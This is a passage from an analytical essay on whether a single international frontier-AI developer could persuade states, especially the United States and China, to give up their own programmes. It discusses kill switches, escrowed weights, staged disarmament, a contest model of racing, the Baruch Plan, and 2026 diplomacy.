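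A shared shut-off gives members a more direct threat. If the United States stopped delivering benefits, Japan could in principle use the kill switches in Forethought's plan to turn off the whole project. That might raise p considerably, but only for serious breaches. A government would not shut down the world's hospitals and banks over a late dividend, and the other members would know that. Each of the nine switches also creates an opportunity for blackmail, mistakes and theft. If each host could switch off only the data centres on its own territory, smaller threats would be more believable.

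Putting data centres in several countries does not free them from American law. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips, which it presents as a way to stop foreign companies from evading existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule applies to data centres anywhere that provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or certain other countries. The limit is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Chips already installed abroad can need American authorisation if their use changes.

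If China joined the sole developer, a data centre in Germany might need the US government's permission to start serving a large Chinese company. Members could ask the United States to exempt the organisation by law before they built anything, though a later US government could try to repeal the exemption.

Another option is escrow, in which a neutral custodian would keep a complete copy of the weights and release it to renouncing states if the developer defaulted. A developer that cheated would then lose its monopoly, which is about the strongest penalty available. American law now makes this slightly easier, because the November rule removed an export control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). But the June order shows that the government can still restrict individual models.

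Releasing a frontier model's weights would be dangerous and irreversible, so the custodian might hesitate even after a clear breach, and the developer might not believe the threat. The custodian's copy would also give thieves another target, and the renouncing states would need many chips to run the model. Releasing an older or narrower model would be safer and a more believable threat. The custodian could hold, for example, a model two generations behind the frontier, good enough for clinics and tax offices but of little use to an attacker. Such a model would protect public services during a dispute, although its release would hurt the developer less.

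### Keeping a way back

A state that gave up frontier AI development could keep a reserve programme, with enough staff, chips and data to resume the work if the developer broke its promises. Japan is in a similar position with nuclear weapons. It has none, but it owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France, and has the expertise to use it. International inspectors monitor its nuclear material.

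Engineers could easily keep in practice by training permitted models under Forethought's threshold of 10^27 FLOP. Under MAGIC's threshold of 10^24 FLOP, they would have almost nothing to practise on, and the reserve would decay much faster.

A reserve programme also looks a lot like preparation for cheating. If 20 states each kept one, the ban would depend on all 20 governments choosing not to use their reserves, and a crisis might prompt several to restart at once. Inspectors could limit this risk by counting the chips and watching for large training runs.

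A reserve AI programme would be worth little to many countries. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey estimate that Europe has about a tenth as much AI computing power in operation as the United States, and they expect a substantial gap to remain through 2030. They think Europeans could pool their computing power by training one model across data centres in several countries. However, nobody has yet demonstrated the newest techniques for this at the scale of the largest training runs, so a European reserve programme that depended on them would be risky.

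The remaining remedy is staged exchange, in which a state closes its programme in steps and the developer delivers benefits at each step, so neither side risks much at any one time. Suppose a state has 320,000 chips, enough to train a model at Forethought's threshold in 90 days, and gives up 32,000 of them each year. After five years it would need 180 days for the same run, and after nine years 900 days. The state would keep most of its bargaining power for several years, while the developer built up a record of delivering.

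The world would wait just as long for the protection the ban is meant to provide. A state that could train a forbidden model in 180 days would still be dangerous, especially if better algorithms shortened the time. Staging also fails at the last step, which removes the state's remaining leverage, so the developer has the most reason to default just after it. A state that foresees this may refuse to take that step, and the developer may then hesitate to deliver benefits for the earlier ones.

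The treaty could omit the last step and let the state keep its final 32,000 chips for permitted work under permanent inspection. Inspectors would probably have many months to notice a forbidden run, and if the developer stopped paying, the state would still have those chips to build on. The developer would have to keep paying for as long as it wanted the chips used only for permitted work.

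## Whether sharing could persuade the United States and China

Even if everyone trusted the promise to share, it would have to be worth more to each state than what that state gave up, which varies greatly. Malawi has no frontier programme, so the ban would only take away an option that it would probably not use for decades. France would give up the hope that a national AI company could catch up. The United States and China would give up the lead itself, or a good chance of taking it, along with the military advantage that might follow. Either could break the monopoly alone, so a sole developer needs both to take part.

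By the most quoted estimate, the United States has 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China has 14 per cent. These figures probably come from Epoch AI's database of large computing clusters. In 2025 Epoch put the shares at about 75 and 15 per cent, but its database covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. The American share may be somewhat too high. If Europe has a tenth as much computing power as the United States, as Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey estimate, it holds about 7 per cent, which would leave only 5 per cent for Japan, India, South Korea, the Gulf and everyone else. The Chinese figure also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The American lead in chips is still very large, and far wider than the lead in models, where the best Chinese systems trail by months.

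### A race with a consolation prize

Economists often study races with a model called a contest. Suppose two equal rivals compete for a prize worth W. Each decides how much effort to spend, measured in the same units as the prize, and its chance of winning is its share of the total effort. They agree beforehand that the winner will give the loser a share s of the prize. If one rival spends x and the other spends y, the first can expect to gain:

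sW + (1 − 2s)W × x ÷ (x + y) − x

The rival gets sW whatever happens, so it competes only for the difference between winning and losing, (1 − 2s)W. It raises its effort until one more unit would add less than one unit to its expected gain. Equal rivals end up choosing the same effort:

x = (1 − 2s)W ÷ 4

In a race for a prize worth 100, each side spends 25 if the loser gets nothing and 15 if the loser gets 20 per cent of the prize. Sharing raises each side's expected gain from 25 to 35 because both sides spend less on the race. If the effort to win includes skipping safety tests, sharing also makes the race safer.

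The United States and China are not equal, however. Suppose the follower must spend four times as much as the leader on each unit of effort, perhaps because its chips are worse. The leader then has an 80 per cent chance of winning.

| Race for a prize of 100 | Each side's spending | Leader's expected gain | Follower's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, loser gets nothing | 25 | 25 | 25 |
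| Equal rivals, loser gets 20 | 15 | 35 | 35 |
| Unequal rivals, loser gets nothing | 16 | 64 | 4 |
| Unequal rivals, loser gets 20 | 9.6 | 58.4 | 22.4 |
| Leader gives the follower its technology, loser gets nothing | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Sharing the prize also slows the unequal race, but it leaves the leader 5.6 worse off. In this model, a leader gains from sharing only if its chance of winning is below about 71 per cent. The American chance would be 84 per cent if it matched the US share of the two countries' combined computing power, and the United States should then refuse. If the narrow gap between the two countries' AI models is a better guide to the odds, the United States might do well to accept. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States has an advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. The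 two governments could therefore disagree about the odds, and so about what share would be fair.

A leader that fears accidents has another reason to share. If it put the loss from a catastrophe at 500, reducing the risk of one by a little over one percentage point would be enough to make the rule worthwhile.

Sharing technology has the opposite effect (last row of the table) because it makes the follower a stronger competitor, so both sides spend more. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a formal model of risky technology races, that sharing technology can intensify a race. A sole developer that wanted a rival to compete less would do better to send money or medicines than training methods, at least until the rival had closed its own programme.

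### Room for a deal

A sole developer would go further than a consolation prize because it would end the race. In the unequal example, racing is worth 64 to the leader and 4 to the follower, and the other 32 of the 100 at stake is lost in the competition. If they ran a single joint project at little extra cost, any split that gave the follower between 4 and 36 would leave both better off. Forethought's formula would give China $0.9 billion of a $100 billion profit if it bought no equity, which is well below that range.

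If each side cares only about the gap between them, no deal can leave both better off than racing. Racing gives the leader an expected advantage of 60, which is 80 minus 20, since the two sides' costs cancel out. Giving the follower exactly 20 would preserve that gap. The follower would refuse any less, and the leader would refuse to give more. This is an extreme assumption, since a state that cared only about the gap would not even mind an accident that hurt both sides equally. But it explains why a government might turn down a large sum of money.

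Political scientists call this a concern for relative gains. Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that states often reject deals that would benefit them because a partner would benefit more. Robert Powell (1991) replied that this happens when the partner could use its gain to threaten them without losing much itself. Frontier AI may well meet Powell's condition, given what current models can do in a cyberattack. In June, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled ahead of the United States in AI (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

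A government with that fear would want power as well as income. Model weights, vetoes and computers on its own territory would make it stronger relative to the supplier, while money, medicines and supervised API access would improve life in the country without adding much to its power. Malawi might accept the ban in return for those benefits alone, but China probably would not.

Sharing defensive tools is a possible compromise. If the sole developer gave both countries its best software patches and its best systems for detecting engineered viruses, each would have less to fear from the other's influence over the developer. But some defences could backfire, such as a very good missile shield, which would worry a rival that relied on its missiles to deter an attack.

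Offering more to stronger rivals also gives them a reason to build up before they sign. In the model, a follower's expected gain from a winner-takes-all race is the prize multiplied by the square of its chance of winning. If it raised that chance from 20 to 30 per cent, the least it would accept would rise from 4 to 9 per cent of the prize. Early talk of generous compensation might therefore speed up the race.

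### The American case for joining

Forethought makes the most detailed case that the United States would join. Its "Intelsat for AGI" would give the country 52 per cent of the votes, letting it entrench its dominance through a monopoly that it largely controlled.

According to Forethought, partners would also share the cost. If the United States were going to end up wholly dominant, their scientists might become reluctant to help it build AGI. American scientists might also be more willing to join an international project than a government one, and to accept its security rules. Countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines could supply the project first, or even sell their best chips only to it.

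The argument about cost sharing is weaker than it sounds, because partners who pay for part of the project also take part of the profit. Sharing costs helps mainly if the United States cannot raise the capital alone. The arguments about talent and chips are stronger, because both are hard to buy. But the United States already has much of the cooperation on chips it wants. The Netherlands and Japan have restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China since 2023, without receiving a vote on American AI in return.

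Forethought also lists threats other countries could make. Besides withholding chipmaking machines, they could bar their citizens from working on American AI projects or close their markets to American AI products. They could build a rival programme, an "Airbus for AGI", or even threaten cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. Forethought admits that many of these demands are very unlikely today. It expects governments to behave very differently if they believe AGI is close, because they would then risk losing all their power. It also argues that the threats need not be very credible, since the United States would be giving up so little.

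Whether sharing could persuade the United States depends in large part on whether its leaders expect an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves AI research so fast that decades of progress might take a year or so. If they think AI is only as important as electricity or the internet, cost savings would matter most, and those are modest. If they expect an explosion, they would give up far more for allies and secure chip supplies, and their allies would threaten more. Forethought thinks its project is more likely in the explosive case but considers the milder case more probable. By Forethought's account, the United States would therefore probably not face the conditions most likely to persuade it.

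### What would be left for China

The terms that might attract the United States would make the project less attractive to China. Forethought leaves China out of the founding group because it presumes the United States would not accept China as a founder. It would still encourage China to join later, and it excludes Taiwan from the founding group partly to make that easier. But China could not buy chips that were sold only to an American-led project. Forethought also suggests that suppliers could promise not to sell to countries that are not in good standing, possibly including China and Russia.

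China could buy only a little influence. If it bought all 23 per cent of the equity on sale in a project costing $1 trillion, it would pay about $256 billion. The nine founders would still hold 67 per cent of the votes, just enough to make major decisions without China. China would also have to stop frontier training at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, whose free models now give it influence in many poorer countries.

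Giving China real power would require a very different design. If the United States and China each held 34 per cent of the votes, each could block a major decision but could not set prices alone. Beijing might find that worth considering, but Washington would lose the control that is meant to persuade it to join.

Access to American chips is also a weaker inducement than it was. The most advanced AI chip that China may buy is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and only under licence. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of them because it was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If Chinese factories catch up, a threat to cut off chips will lose its force, and China may regret any treaty it signed while it still depended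 on imports. The treaty would therefore have to offer benefits that China would still want once it could make its own advanced chips.

The United States would also have to believe that China had stopped. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* relies on national regulators that are independent of politicians, which is unlikely under one-party rule. Even if Beijing were sincere, local officials could cause trouble, because AI companies bring their cities investment and prestige. In 2016 officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into air-quality monitors to lower the pollution readings, and the central government had to send its own inspectors into the provinces. A treaty would do better to require competent inspectors who can check the facts for themselves. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already inspects some Chinese nuclear facilities in cooperation with state bodies, so foreign inspection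 is conceivable there.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States once offered its main rival a similar bargain. In March 1946 a committee advising the State Department proposed an international Atomic Development Authority, which would own or manage the world's uranium and all dangerous nuclear plants. The authority would license safer uses, such as research, to individual countries. It would also spread its plants around the world so that no state could gain much by seizing those on its territory.

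Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented an amended version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Under it, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only after the system of control was working. Baruch also insisted on swift punishment for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and then discuss controls. The Soviet government objected that the Americans would keep their bombs, and their knowledge of how to make more, while foreign inspectors learned about Soviet mines and factories. It also objected to losing its veto in a body where most members sided with the United States, and to an outside authority that could decide how much nuclear energy the Soviet economy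 received. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet agreement, so it went no further.

China would have much the same objections to Forethought's design. It would stop training at once and receive benefits later, under a voting system that the United States dominated. Baruch's offer was more generous in one respect, because the United States would eventually have handed over its dangerous plants as well as its bombs, whereas Forethought's design would leave the United States with half of the project's computers.

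The failure of 1946 does not prove that a fairer offer would also fail. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and probably no American terms would have stopped him. China's position is also stronger than the Soviet Union's was in 1946, three years before its first bomb. Chinese companies already have models close to the frontier, so China has more to offer in a negotiation and more to lose by accepting a poor deal.

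### Where the two governments stand

Neither government has publicly considered giving up its frontier programme, and in the autumn of 2026 both rejected much smaller restraints. After Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on 12 September for companies to slow down, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The state-backed Global Times accused Amodei of trying to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that President Trump called the safety warnings a "hoax" in the same week.

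A week later, in his speech to the UN General Assembly, Trump ruled out any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He might not consider an organisation globalist if America held most of the votes, but it would still be a treaty body with power over American companies.

When Xi Jinping visited the White House later in September, the two governments did agree on a narrower step, setting up a channel to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents. According to the White House, both leaders accepted the term "super intelligence" for the technology (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The American side calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue.

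In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. But he warned against "illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the alerts to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on.

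On 16 November, three days before the leaders met again, the US Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to advanced chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected and that Chinese commentators called the rule a new source of friction.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi asked for closer coordination against AI risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation at the same summit. The next day Bessent announced the two presidents' agreement that no major military operation should start without human involvement. He added that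 the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Otherwise the leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

The military agreement shows that the two rivals can accept a limit that applies equally to both and leaves their relative strength unchanged. Giving up frontier training would meet neither condition, at least on Forethought's terms. The relationship is also fragile. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 and that the two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

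Opinion among Chinese experts seems to match the official line. In *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, Kanchwala (2026) reported on 3 December that Chinese AI specialists had rejected the American executives' calls to slow down and preferred to keep innovating while improving safety. The specialists were not speaking for the government, although the headline calls them "Chinese Leaders".

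### The declaration by 22 leaders

Other governments want more oversight of frontier AI. On 21 September the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. They asked companies to accept mandatory tests and independent evaluation before releasing a model, and asked UN members to consider a new institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI systems cross agreed capability thresholds.

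The declaration is not binding and does not define the thresholds. It also does not call for a pause or slowdown, according to enikos.gr's *AI*, which relays an interview Stubb gave to Politico. Stubb would prefer a body like the IAEA, which inspects but does not develop anything. He was willing to leave open whether the new body would belong to the UN, so that nobody would reject it for that reason alone.

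Neither the United States nor China signed the joint statement calling for binding safety measures on frontier AI. Britain, France, Japan and India were also missing at the launch, the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported in *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*. Of the nine founders in Forethought's plan, at least Germany, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands signed. Forethought hopes that a small group of democracies will form a coalition first and then bargain with the United States. These four could be the start of one, but they signed only a request for oversight and have not offered money, staff or chips for a joint laboratory.

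### Pooling without the two powers

Middle powers could instead pool their resources and train their own frontier models, as Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey recommend. Many of the world's leading AI researchers come from outside the United States and China. European and allied data centres together might be large enough for a competitive training run, though keeping up afterwards would take much more investment.

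France is the most openly interested. President Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that every region should have its own computing power and language models, and that France intended to compete at the frontier. CFG, a European think tank, describes a plan by France, Germany and the European Commission to launch a non-profit European Frontier AI Initiative in early 2026. CFG supports the plan as a way to build more reliable models.

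Finland has a more modest aim. In *AI and a Case for European Confidence*, a speech given in London, its foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, compared computing power with the reserves of essential goods that a country keeps for a crisis. She wants Europe to have enough chips, infrastructure and expertise to keep functioning when markets or politics turn against it, and says this "has nothing to do with the race for frontier AI". A sole developer could not accommodate Macron's aim, but it could accommodate hers fairly easily by letting Europe run permitted models on its own chips.

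A third competitor would also make the race more expensive. In the contest model, three equal rivals competing for a prize of 100 would spend about 67 in total, compared with 50 for two. A European project would probably be much weaker than the other two, so it would increase spending by less than this. But if it took fewer precautions in order to catch up, it could add to the danger that a sole developer is supposed to reduce.

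The project might still help bring about a treaty. A coalition that could train a frontier model would have something to give up, so the United States would have more reason to offer it votes as well as benefits. Its members would have to decide early, because the project would take years and large sums of public money. They would also be asking voters to fund a programme that might be most valuable as something to give up in negotiations.
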